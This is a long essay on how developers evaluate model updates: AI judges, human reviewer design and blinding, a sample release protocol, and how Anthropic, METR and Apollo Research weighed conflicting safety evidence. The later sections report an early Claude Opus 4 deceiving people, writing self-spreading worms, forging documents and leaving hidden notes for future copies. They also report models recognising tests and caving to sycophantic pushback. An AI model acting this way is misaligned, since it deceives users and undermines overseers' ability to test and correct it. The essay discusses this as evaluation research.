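A developer can save a little more human review through stratified sampling, with people rating more of the outputs where the judge is unreliable. In Kim's example, the judge scores 500 outputs of each of two kinds, with an R² of 0.8 for the first and 0.3 for the second. To match the precision of 200 human ratings, people need to rate 33 of the first kind and 61 of the second, or 94 in all. Rating 150 of the first and 45 of the second would give the same precision but take 195 ratings.

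That comparison overstates the benefit of stratified sampling, because few developers would choose such a bad split. Reviewing an equal share of both kinds would take about 102 ratings, so the ideal split saves only eight. In Kim's other examples, the saving over equal shares reached 12.9% when the judge was far better on one kind of output than on the other, but was just over 2% when the gap was moderate. A better reason to stratify is to make sure the sample includes rare but important requests, such as those about suicide.

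### How much work a judge can save

Although the judge in the example of 10,200 prompts agreed with people on 85% of pairs, it did not quite double the value of the reviewers' work, so it could not replace most of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a gain of this size is close to the best one can expect when the model under test is as good as the judge.

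Their result starts from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. However many outputs the judge scores, an unbiased correction can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose a judge marks a model's answers right or wrong, and its marks are correct no more often than the answers are. If the marks are at least as accurate as coin flips, ρ² can't exceed one half, so the judge can reduce the number of human labels the developer needs by at most half. This is usually the case with a new flagship model, which is likely to be better than any model available to judge it.

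The theorem doesn't directly cover two closely matched models, where the new one wins about half the time and the judge agrees with people more often than that. The formula for the factor still applies, though. If people and the judge each favour the new model about half the time and agree on a share a of the pairs, the factor is 1/(4a(1 − a)). That is 1.1 at 65% agreement and 1.6 at 80%, and it reaches two only at about 85%.

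A high rate of agreement can be worthless. Suppose a model answers 95% of questions correctly and a judge marks a random 95% of its answers correct. The judge agrees with the truth about 90% of the time and its average score is exactly right, but it can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Its scores would be no use to a developer who didn't already know the model's accuracy.

A judge that is weaker than the models it scores can also reverse their ranking. Dorner and colleagues consider yes-or-no questions on which several models are right whenever the judge is right, and sometimes when the judge is wrong. The best model correctly answers the most questions that the judge gets wrong, so it disagrees with the judge most often and receives the lowest score.

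In their experiments with multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, automated judging could at best reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of less than two in almost every case, and often by much less. The clearest exception was when leading models judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. The limit also doesn't hold when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. For example, checking whether a picture contains the three apples requested is easier than generating the picture, so automated judges may reduce human checking more for faults of that kind than for subtle differences in quality.

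Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human-labelled searches, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding 60,000 searches judged by Claude 3 Sonnet, at a cost of $946, reduced it to 3.50. Having people label about 18 more searches would have achieved the same reduction. Only 3,000 model-judged searches gave nearly the same precision as 60,000, so most of the money was unnecessary.

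The method was still useful in production. Divekar used 100 human labels, which took experts two hours, and 8,400 AI judgements to rank three versions of a search system, and an A/B test confirmed the order. The AI judge alone could not separate the versions because it overrated all of them. This is encouraging, but one correct ranking is modest evidence because three versions can be ranked in only six ways.

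If the aim is to certify that faults are rare, an AI judge may do more harm than good. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use a small human-labelled sample to estimate how often the judge flags faulty outputs and how often it wrongly flags sound ones. Suppose the developer wants to show that fewer than 5% of outputs are faulty, and the judge flags 80% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones. If exactly 5% were faulty, the judge would flag

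0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05 = 13.5%

A model should pass if the judge flags clearly fewer than 13.5% of its outputs. But 100 human labels leave so much doubt about the judge's 10% false-alarm rate that Feng and colleagues' safety margin lowers the pass mark to below 9%. Even a flawless model would usually fail, because the judge would flag about 10% of its outputs. It would pass on the human labels alone, since finding no more than one fault in 100 outputs is enough for 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 5%.

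Feng and colleagues show that the judge does help if it is accurate enough, and that this is easier to achieve when the limit is looser. With a limit of 25% and a judge that flags 90% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, 100 human labels plus 10,000 judged outputs are about as useful as 130 human labels alone.

When human labels are very scarce, the developer can accept a little bias to get a steadier estimate. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) do this in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* by keeping the judge's estimated error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. At best, a version that also groups outputs by the judge's confidence had a mean squared error about 30% lower than the best competing method, with the largest gains where labels were fewest. The method still needs some human labels.

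### Qualities that nobody asked about

Correcting a judge for a known bias towards long answers can make it less accurate. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), length had a correlation of 0.79 with human scores on one collection of summaries, and correcting for length made the judge worse at picking out the best ones. The correction helped on another test, where length was unrelated to quality. A developer needs a comparison with human judgements to tell which situation applies.

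*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of human labels to estimate how features such as length or tone make an AI judge's scores differ from people's. The method can test many features at once and gives a margin of error for each estimate. But the analyst has to choose the features, so if flattery is not on the list, the results will not identify it as the reason for a gap.

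More human labels won't help if the reviewers are answering the wrong question. Suppose OpenAI had asked people which version of GPT-4o they preferred and used an AI judge that explained 90% of the variation in their answers. About 22 human ratings, combined with the judge's scores, would then have given as precise an estimate as 200 human ratings alone. But that estimate would have measured how much people liked a model that flattered them.

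## What procedure makes a spot check trustworthy?

A spot check can cover enough outputs and still mislead, because the result also depends on who judges them and how. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) used a weak design in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. They had developed a way to train image generators against a score without spoiling the pictures, and they compared its pictures with those from other methods on the first 30 prompts of their test set. A single author of the paper judged each comparison.

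The published protocol doesn't mention hiding which method made each picture, and an author would probably recognise the new method's style anyway. With one judgement per comparison, nobody can check whether a second person would have agreed. With only 30 prompts and no ties, a method has to win at least 21 for the result to be statistically significant.

Han and colleagues disclosed the annotator's role and sensibly asked about text accuracy and visual quality separately. Their method may well do less damage than the standard one, since automatic scores not used in training also favoured it. But the human evaluation adds little support, because an author who hoped the method worked could have produced the same result.

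### Choosing the reviewers

Reviewers need to know enough to recognise a fault, and the crowdworkers who ranked a professional translator last evidently did not. Careless reviewers can do similar damage on easier tasks. Otani, Togashi and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation*, asked several groups of crowdworkers to rate how real 200 pictures looked, from 1 to 5. Half were photographs and half were generated by Stable Diffusion. The least-screened group gave the photographs 4.78 and the generated pictures 3.81, a gap of 0.97. Workers with the platform's "Masters" qualification took about twice as long over each picture and gave 4.58 and 2.65, a gap of 1.93. The first group's gap was half as large, apparently because its members paid less attention. A developer who used inattentive reviewers to compare a new model with the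 old one could easily miss a decline.

The people who know most about how a model should behave often helped build it, and they may want it to launch. They are the right people to explore the model and help write the criteria, but people outside the team should do the counting. The reviewers' pay shouldn't depend on the verdict. METR, for example, paid its software maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. It also helps to include some reviewers whose complaints the developer has never used in training, because a model can learn to avoid the mistakes that familiar reviewers look for.

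### Choosing what they see

The team needs both a random sample of real requests and a set of deliberately difficult prompts, and should report the results separately. Difficult prompts seem to make reviewers less consistent. Otani and colleagues measured agreement about realism at 0.41 for ordinary photo captions but only 0.13 for a collection of long, misspelled and otherwise awkward prompts, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

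Some of the sample should be whole conversations, since excessive validation can build up over many turns. Translation researchers have also moved toward evaluating whole texts. For the 2025 competition, Kocmi and colleagues selected difficult texts and supplied them as complete documents of several paragraphs.

Reviewers also need the exact version that users will get, with the same system prompt, memory, tools and default settings. Anthropic learned this from the Claude Code memory bug. It also made a model worse by adding one line to a system prompt, a 100-word limit. If engineers change anything after the review, they should repeat the parts of the review that the change could affect.

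### Hiding the models and shuffling the order

The coordinator should remove the models' names and put the new model's answer on the left in a random half of the pairs. Suppose a reviewer slightly favors the left-hand answer and picks it 55% of the time when the models are equally good. If the new model is always on the left, its win rate rises by five points even though it is no better. Randomizing the sides makes the reviewer's habit add noise to the result instead of consistently favoring one model.

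The same person should read both models' answers to a prompt, so that a harsh reviewer is equally harsh to both. In *Pearmut*, which describes their free tool for running such reviews, Zouhar and Kocmi (2026) warn that purely random assignment can give a harsh reviewer more answers from one model than from the other.

The order of the prompts matters too, because reviewers speed up as they work. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, found that people reviewing translations became up to 0.2 seconds faster with each passage. At that rate, they would be up to 20 seconds faster per passage after 100 passages. A reviewer who read all the old model's answers first would read the new model's answers faster.

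Reviewers may recognize the new model by its style even when the names are hidden. After they finish judging, the coordinator can ask them to guess which answers came from the new model. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed, and their verdict may partly reflect their expectations of a new model.

### Marking errors as translators do

An overall impression is hard to check, so translation researchers ask reviewers to mark specific errors. The professional annotators in Freitag and colleagues' study did this using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). In MQM, a trained annotator highlights each faulty stretch of text, assigns it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and rates it major or minor. A formula then adds up the penalties to produce a score. Anyone who doubts the score can look at the highlighted words.

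Kocmi and colleagues designed a simpler method, Error Span Annotation (ESA), which supplied most of the human scores in the 2025 competition. The annotator highlights errors and rates their severity without categorising them, then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with all the marks in view. In one of their examples, a system translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with a German verb for entering data. The wrong main verb also made the auxiliary wrong, so the annotator marked two places for one mistake. The MQM formula would count the mistake twice, but the ESA annotator could allow for the overlap and gave the translation 70. The formula also takes twice as many points from a passage twice as long with the same error rate.

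In a comparison on English-to-German translations, annotators using Error Span Annotation (ESA) typically took 34 seconds a passage, and those using Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) took 49. ESA needed only translators or bilingual speakers, while MQM needed specialists who cost twice as much per hour. The two methods ranked the systems equally well.

ESA would need only small changes for chat. A reviewer could mark an error as major if relying on it might harm the user or lead to a bad decision, and minor if it was only irritating. Chat also needs ESA's special mark for omissions, because a reviewer can't highlight a warning that is missing.

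Criteria work better when they describe something reviewers can observe. When Otani and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate a picture's general quality using ordinary rating labels, agreement was 0.18. It rose to 0.39 when they asked whether the picture looked AI-generated or real. Adding more scales is less useful than it seems, because people who like an output tend to rate it higher on every scale. In the summaries Narayanan studied, crowdworkers' ratings of four supposedly separate qualities had an average correlation of 0.54.

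The form should start with an open question about anything that seems wrong, before the list of criteria narrows the reviewer's attention.

### Planting control items

Control items measure the reviewers' error rates. Deliberately faulty items show how many faults reviewers miss, and known-good items, like the already merged patches METR used, show how often they object to acceptable work.

Kocmi and colleagues damaged translations by replacing part of each with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Each annotator saw both the original and the damaged version. ESA annotators scored the damaged one lower 86% of the time, and MQM annotators 78%. But ESA annotators highlighted the random words only 56% of the time, and MQM annotators 76%. If paid translators and specialists miss that much, a release team can't assume its own reviewers notice everything.

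Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, gave professional translators passages with errors already marked, and added fake marks to words that three earlier annotators had all left unmarked. On average, the translators kept 13% of the fake marks in Chinese-to-English passages and 25% in English-to-German ones, but one translator kept 79%. A panel's average would hide a result like that, so the coordinator should check each reviewer's results on the fake marks separately.

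Ten planted faults are enough to identify a very careless reviewer. If the pass mark is eight, a reviewer who catches 90% of faults will pass 93% of the time, and one who catches half will pass about 5% of the time.

The results can also correct the review's estimate of how common a fault is, just as human labels can correct an AI judge's estimate. If the reviewers flag 80% of planted faults, 10% of known-good answers and 24% of the new model's answers, the true fault rate is (0.24 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10), or 20%. But planted faults are often more obvious than real ones. If the reviewers catch only 60% of real faults, the true rate is 28%.

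### Judging separately and measuring agreement

Reviewers should write down their judgements before discussing them. Suppose each of six reviewers has a 10% chance of wrongly complaining that a model flatters people. If they judge independently, the chance that three or more do so is under 2%, so three complaints are strong evidence that the model does flatter people. If they have already talked, one persuasive colleague may have prompted all three complaints.

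A second look is worthwhile once everyone has recorded a judgement. Riley and colleagues found that translators added 30–41% more errors when they went back over their own marks, and 55–59% more when they went over another translator's. Afterwards, separate groups of translators also agreed more often about which translation of a passage was better, with agreement for English to German rising from 57% to as much as 66%. Deference to one another's marks can't explain this increase, because the groups had no members in common.

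The usual statistic for agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers each flag 10 of 100 answers, and both flag five of the same answers. They agree on 90% of the answers, but α is only about 0.45, because they disagree on 10 answers and would have disagreed on about 18 if each had flagged 10 at random. If they had flagged entirely different answers, they would still agree on 80%, but α would be slightly below zero.

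Researchers often treat an agreement score of 0.667 as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026) found that agreement between professional MQM annotators' scores fell well below that on translations from a 2023 competition. The annotators agreed less about minor errors than major ones. When one annotator found no errors in a passage, another seldom agreed, probably because the passages were long and people disagree about whether a subtle imperfection is an error.

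Evaluations that often disagree about individual outputs can still agree on which model is better. When Kocmi and colleagues compared their MQM scores with those from an earlier MQM evaluation of the same translations, the correlation for individual passages was 0.19. Yet the two evaluations put about 95% of system pairs in the same order, because random disagreements average out over many passages. This is less reassuring for comparing a new model with its predecessor, since the two are probably closer in quality than most of those pairs.

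Measuring agreement among reviewers is most useful for finding problems with a review. If agreement is low on whether an answer contains a factual error, the criteria may be unclear or some reviewers may lack the knowledge to judge, and the team can read the disputed answers to see which. If agreement is low on which answer is nicer to read, tastes may differ, and adding reviewers will help more than improving the instructions.

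### Whether another panel would reach the same result

Few published human evaluations give enough detail for anyone to repeat them. Otani and colleagues surveyed 37 papers on image generation, and 20 included a human evaluation. Only four reported how many ratings each picture had received, and none reported how well the raters agreed. Zouhar and Kocmi reviewed 82 papers on translation models from leading 2025 conferences and found that 55 had no human evaluation at all.

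The ReproHum project set out to test how repeatable human evaluations are in language research. The research centre CiTIUS's project summary, *ReproHum*, describes plans to develop a method for repeating these evaluations and to try it in several laboratories. For the project, Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, repeated part of a 2020 study of computer-written explanations for fact-checks. People ranked three explanations for each of 40 inputs by how well they covered the important points. The numbers differed slightly from the original study's, but the results supported its main conclusions, though one successful repetition doesn't show how often other evaluations would hold up.

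Annotators may not reproduce even their own scores. Kocmi and colleagues had annotators review the same translations again after two months, and the correlation between their first and second scores was 0.40 with ESA and 0.19 with MQM. The number of errors marked also depended heavily on who the annotators were. The study's MQM annotators marked an average of 0.53 errors per passage, compared with 3.37 in the earlier MQM evaluation.

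A developer can't safely compare this release's error count with a different panel's count for the last release. If the count doubles, the change of reviewers may explain more of the increase than the change of model. The same people should examine both models during the same review.

### Turning a doubt into a test

A tester who feels that a model is slightly off can start by collecting the replies that prompted this, along with the old model's replies to the same messages. The team then defines the behaviour narrowly enough for two people to agree on whether a reply shows it. For example, they can narrow "too flattering" to praising a plan without mentioning a flaw that would probably make it fail, and reviewers can then count the replies that do this.

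Next, someone writes new prompts that could elicit the behaviour. The tester's original examples can't be used for measurement because the tester chose them for the new model's bad replies. The new prompts should include some sound plans, since otherwise a model that criticised everything would look perfect. Both models answer the prompts, and reviewers who don't know which model wrote each reply count how often the behaviour appears. If the current model may already have the fault, as GPT-4o did in March 2025, the team should also test an older version.

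Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) used an automated version of this process in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. An AI model called the auditor receives a written description of a situation to create, then plays the user and any surrounding software for up to 30 turns. For their coding tests, they used 12 descriptions and a rewording of each, so that the results depended less on exact phrasing. They also labelled 65 transcripts by hand to choose an AI judge, and found that judges matched these labels better when they graded one quality at a time.

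An artificial test can miss a fault if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared transcripts of ordinary audits with real conversations, it chose the audit as the more realistic one only 10% of the time. Ahlqvist and colleagues then had the model criticise the auditor's drafts so that the auditor could improve them, which raised the figure to 26%. In these more realistic conversations, Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 tended to abandon their assessment when a sympathetic user pushed back once, a fault that a crude test for flattery might have missed.

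The revisions also drew some conversations away from their intended subject, especially when GPT-5.5 was the model under test. Someone should therefore read a few transcripts to check that they still test the intended behaviour.

### A complete protocol for a chat update

Before anyone sees the results, the team should decide what result would block the release, because a bad result is easy to explain away when the team wants to launch the model. It should also decide in advance when to stop collecting judgements. If the two models are equally good and the team checks for a statistically significant difference at five points during the review, it will find one about 14% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Zouhar and Kocmi's tool hides the results unless someone asks for them, partly to discourage people from making these decisions midway.

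The invented protocol below compares an update with the current model. It needs a coordinator, six testers who know how the model should behave, and twelve reviewers from outside the team that built it. It allows two minutes to read and mark each answer, which is about how long annotators took per translation in Zouhar and Kocmi's tool.

| Step | People | Outputs | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the version, write the criteria and blocking rule, prepare the samples | Coordinator, 2 testers | 10 control pairs | 12 |
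| Compare answers blind | 12 reviewers | 300 random pairs, 60 of them read twice, plus the control pairs | 32 |
| Hold open conversations | 6 testers | 24 long conversations, 12 with each model | 12 |
| Test one specific doubt | 2 testers, 3 reviewers | 90 prompts, both models | 15 |
| Check major errors and write up the results | Coordinator, 2 reviewers | Every answer with a major error | 8 |
| **Total** | **19 people** | | **79** |

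In the blind comparison, each reviewer reads 25 new pairs, five that a colleague also reads, and the ten control pairs. In each control pair, one answer contains a planted fault and experts have already approved the other. The 40 pairs take two hours and 40 minutes. The coordinator replaces anyone who catches fewer than eight of the planted faults. Among twelve careful reviewers, about one will fail by bad luck, so it is wise to have a spare reviewer.

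The testers work separately. Each has two half-hour conversations with each model, without knowing which is which, and writes down anything that seems wrong before speaking to the others.

The team writes two conditions, either of which blocks the launch. The first is that two reviewers independently confirm a major error of a listed kind, such as encouraging someone to abandon medical treatment. The second is that, in the test of a specific doubt, the new model shows the fault on at least nine more of 60 prompts than the old model does. If both models have a true fault rate of 20%, the second condition will wrongly block the update about 3% of the time. If the new model's rate has risen to 45%, the condition will block the update about 90% of the time.

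Suppose twelve reviewers judge 300 pairs of answers blind and prefer the new model in 56% of them. If each reviewer's judgements have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the 300 judgements may be worth only about 88 independent ones, so this result is compatible with a tie. The review is much better at finding faults, because the new model's 300 answers will very probably include an example of any fault that affects at least 1% of its output.

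Meanwhile, three of the six testers write that one of the models oversells their ideas. Two of them write 60 business plans with a serious flaw and 30 sound ones, and add a message to each in which the user objects to any criticism. This takes them three hours each. Three reviewers then spend three hours each reading the 180 exchanges. The old model endorses 12 of the flawed plans and the new one 27, while both models endorse almost the same number of sound plans. The difference of 15 exceeds the limit of nine, so the update doesn't launch until the team fixes the fault and tests again.

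The testers should write new plans for that second test. If engineers have used the first 60 plans to correct the model, it may have learned to criticise those plans but still flatter users about others.

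## What do laboratories say they do when the signals conflict?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it also described how it had decided to release the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI were facing criticism at the time for publishing system cards, which describe a model and its tests, late or not at all.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) states that the company's safety policy required tests in three areas where a model might contribute to a catastrophe: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and the ability to act autonomously. The results determined which safeguards the model needed, and Anthropic had to confirm that they were in place before releasing the model. One team ran the tests and wrote a report, and a second team criticised it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then made the final decision.

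Anthropic tested versions of a model from several points in training, and they had different strengths. To be cautious, it gave the decision-makers every version's scores, not just those of the version it planned to release. A high score meant danger, so including every version made missing a danger less likely but false alarms more likely.

Anthropic also considered the impressions of several outside partners who had probed Opus 4 for weaknesses and reported that it performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards, but it couldn't rule this out, so it released the model with them. A company can act on experts' doubts more easily when it has an option between launching as planned and not launching at all.

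There was no such rule for faults of manner such as sycophancy. Anthropic tested Opus 4 for sycophancy, partly by having people and software review long conversations in which users claimed supernatural abilities or promoted conspiracy theories. The model usually pushed back, though it sometimes gave in when the user insisted. The company's account of the release decision sets no limit for sycophancy, so we can't tell how a worse result would have affected the decision.

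The safety policy has changed since then. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company's safety record. Calvin objected that the third version of the policy abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility, and listed the delay of the Mythos model among costly things the company had done for safety. A company can evidently hold back a model without a rule requiring it to. But outsiders can check compliance with a flexible policy less easily than with a firm rule, so they mostly have to trust the managers' judgement.

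### Apollo Research's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had also hired Apollo Research, an outside safety group, to look for problems its own staff might have missed. Apollo tested an early version of Opus 4, mostly by giving it system prompts that told it to pursue some goal "at any cost". Apollo found that the model deceived people more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests, the model tried to write self-spreading worms, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

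Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model wasn't capable of causing a catastrophe this way. It still advised against deploying that version, even inside the company.

Anthropic largely agreed about the fault. Its staff had seen similar behaviour and attributed most of it to the model's tendency to obey harmful system prompts. They then found that they had accidentally left the only set of examples with such prompts out of the training data. The omission was only part of the cause, and they had to change the training in several ways. Early versions, for example, had almost always complied when a system prompt told them to help sell sham medical products. The final version complied about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

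Anthropic released the repaired model, so it didn't simply overrule Apollo. But it had no Apollo test results for the final version. It relied on its own checks, including automated audits with similar scenarios, and concluded that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use.

That conclusion may well be right, since Anthropic had found part of the cause and changed the training. It also reasonably complained that the tests' artificial details, such as a company called "SocialMedia Co.", made the real level of risk hard to judge. But this is a better argument against treating the results as a forecast than against repeating the tests. The early and final versions would have faced the same artificial details, so a second run could have shown whether the fault had become less common. Without that run, Anthropic was the only source of evidence that it had met the objection.

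Anthropic published Apollo's conclusions but not how many tests Apollo ran or how often the model schemed. It gave more detail about its own inspection. Staff spent at least 20 hours reading transcripts from several versions of the model. A program also searched 414 transcripts from the final version for signs that the model knew the situation was artificial, and found five. Most such remarks came many turns into a conversation, after staff had already seen how the model behaved.

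### Sixteen employees and one survey

Anthropic has increasingly had to rely on human opinion because its models get nearly everything right on some automated tests of research ability, and those tests can't show whether the next model is dangerously better. The company therefore asks its own staff whether a model could do a junior researcher's job. In 2025, it asked seven researchers this about Claude Sonnet 4.5. None thought it could, although one estimated that the model had roughly doubled their productivity.

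The survey for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, covered 16 people. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), it was the main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer respondents could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

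Five of the 16 participants initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly said so. In the first version of its review, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a no. In the revised version, METR assumes that Anthropic will correct the mistake.

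METR considered the survey's small sample of 16 employees a minor weakness and its answer choices a significant one. An employee who thought there was a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior researcher would have ticked the same box as one who put the chance at 1%. Surveying more people would not have fixed this. METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people write in any percentage.

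The follow-up was also one-sided, which could have biased the count even if the conversations were neutral. Suppose four people misread the question, and two wrongly answered yes while two wrongly answered no. If the company contacts only those who answered yes, it corrects the first two answers and leaves the others, so the number of worrying answers can fall but not rise. METR worried that employees might also feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard.

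The survey's wording may have added to this. Its title named the danger level being considered, and its opening line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. Another label referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR also doubted that people can accurately judge a model's effect on their own work, a question it had studied in controlled trials with programmers. It was especially sceptical when people who had spent little time with a model estimated what it could do at its best.

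METR later agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's original report alone. It was persuaded partly by its own tests and partly by months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The people deciding on the release in February couldn't have had the evidence from those months. Their decision may have been correct, but METR's later agreement doesn't show that the survey was a good basis for it.

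A survey of more than 16 employees was feasible, since Anthropic surveyed 132 engineers and researchers for a study of how its staff use Claude. If 16 randomly chosen employees all say no, up to 17% of the staff could still disagree, compared with about 2% if 132 all say no. Missing that minority matters because a few people who have learned to get the most out of a model may be right when most of their colleagues are wrong.

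But a bigger sample won't help if nobody knows what the answers mean. In its system card for Mythos Preview, a later model, Anthropic reported a fourfold gain in productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the company meant by this figure and how far it believed it. Taken literally, the figure would mean the company gained as much as if each technical employee did four hours of work in every hour. Employees might give the same figure because the model sped up a few of their tasks, which is a much smaller claim.

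### Outside reviews

METR then reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which was published in August and covered the company's models as of 15 July. The report lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. It also includes Claude's review of the company's risk assessment, though Claude is not an independent reviewer.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the company's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing unintended aims. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, rather than because of the safeguards or the training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal the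 risk if it were higher. After seeing some examples that the company withheld from the public, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The doubt about Anthropic's methods is the most serious of these criticisms. If a test would give the same reassuring result for a safe model and a dangerous one, the result is no evidence of safety. OpenAI's offline evaluations of GPT-4o had the same weakness in detecting flattery.

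In November, METR published two documents based on much greater access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster.

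| Review in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, Opus 4.6 (May) | Risk report and some private documents | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing | Risk very low, but the company's evidence was inadequate |
| Misalignment (October) | Internal version of the August risk report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing | Risk low, mainly because of limited capabilities |
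| Automated research (November) | Internal report and extensive private data | Could redact; removed most of the key evidence from the companion assessment | Risk low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed |

Anthropic and METR disagreed about how to word one result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

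With any realistic margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 means the true value could be above or below two. The public wording matched Anthropic's best guess but left out the uncertainty, so a reader would naturally have assumed that the figure was well below two. A one-line summary of a test can mislead managers in the same way.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to be an effective check. In September, Amodei promised a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. SE Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties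 to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

METR's sharp published criticisms are evidence that it doesn't just approve whatever Anthropic sends it. The point about authority is harder to answer, because reviews published after a decision can't block it, though they may improve the next one. METR published its review of Opus 4.6 three months after the release, and its reviews of the August report three months or more after the date that report covers.

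Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions, which is a different question from whether a new model is good enough to release to the public.

### The auditors due by the end of 2026

Outside review will soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed voluntary safety commitments with the White House. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. In December, the White House announced the first deadlines, naming SpaceX in place of xAI. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to "monitor model safety", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline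 for external auditor*. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will aim to have an independent committee of each board review compliance.

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A lab could hire an auditor on time and get the report long after several new models have been released.

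The auditors may also say little about the kind of fault that GPT-4o's testers noticed. The internal controls are meant to ensure, among other things, that models do not "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which does not cover a chatbot that praises bad business plans. Unless a company chooses to define safety more broadly, it could satisfy its auditor and still release another sycophantic model.

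### Rules for ordinary quality

For faults of this kind, users depend mainly on what each company has promised to do. In 2025 OpenAI promised to let qualitative evidence block a launch. It also said that it needed to be "critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing", which gives testers' doubts some weight, but it didn't say how much. A manager who looked into the doubts for an hour and then launched the model could claim to have been critical of the metrics.

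After its Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic began requiring a wider set of evaluations, a gradual rollout and a "soak period" for any change that might make the model less intelligent. During the soak period, the company watches the change in use before going further. These steps allow more time to find faults through either scores or human checks, but they don't settle which to believe when the two disagree.

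Ban and colleagues applied a stricter rule, though for training rather than release: they vetoed pictures with a detected fault. Garbled writing is visible in a single picture, so one detector checks each picture alone. A drift towards photorealism is hard to judge from one picture, so another detector compares the picture with the original model's version for the same prompt, with the pair presented in both orders. Neither detector applies when the user asked for what it detects.

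Even this veto, which looks automatic, depends on what a few people think a user meant. To check the program that sorted prompts by how much freedom they allowed, two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts without seeing the program's labels. They agreed with it 89.5% of the time on whether a prompt was strict.

### How often are the testers right?

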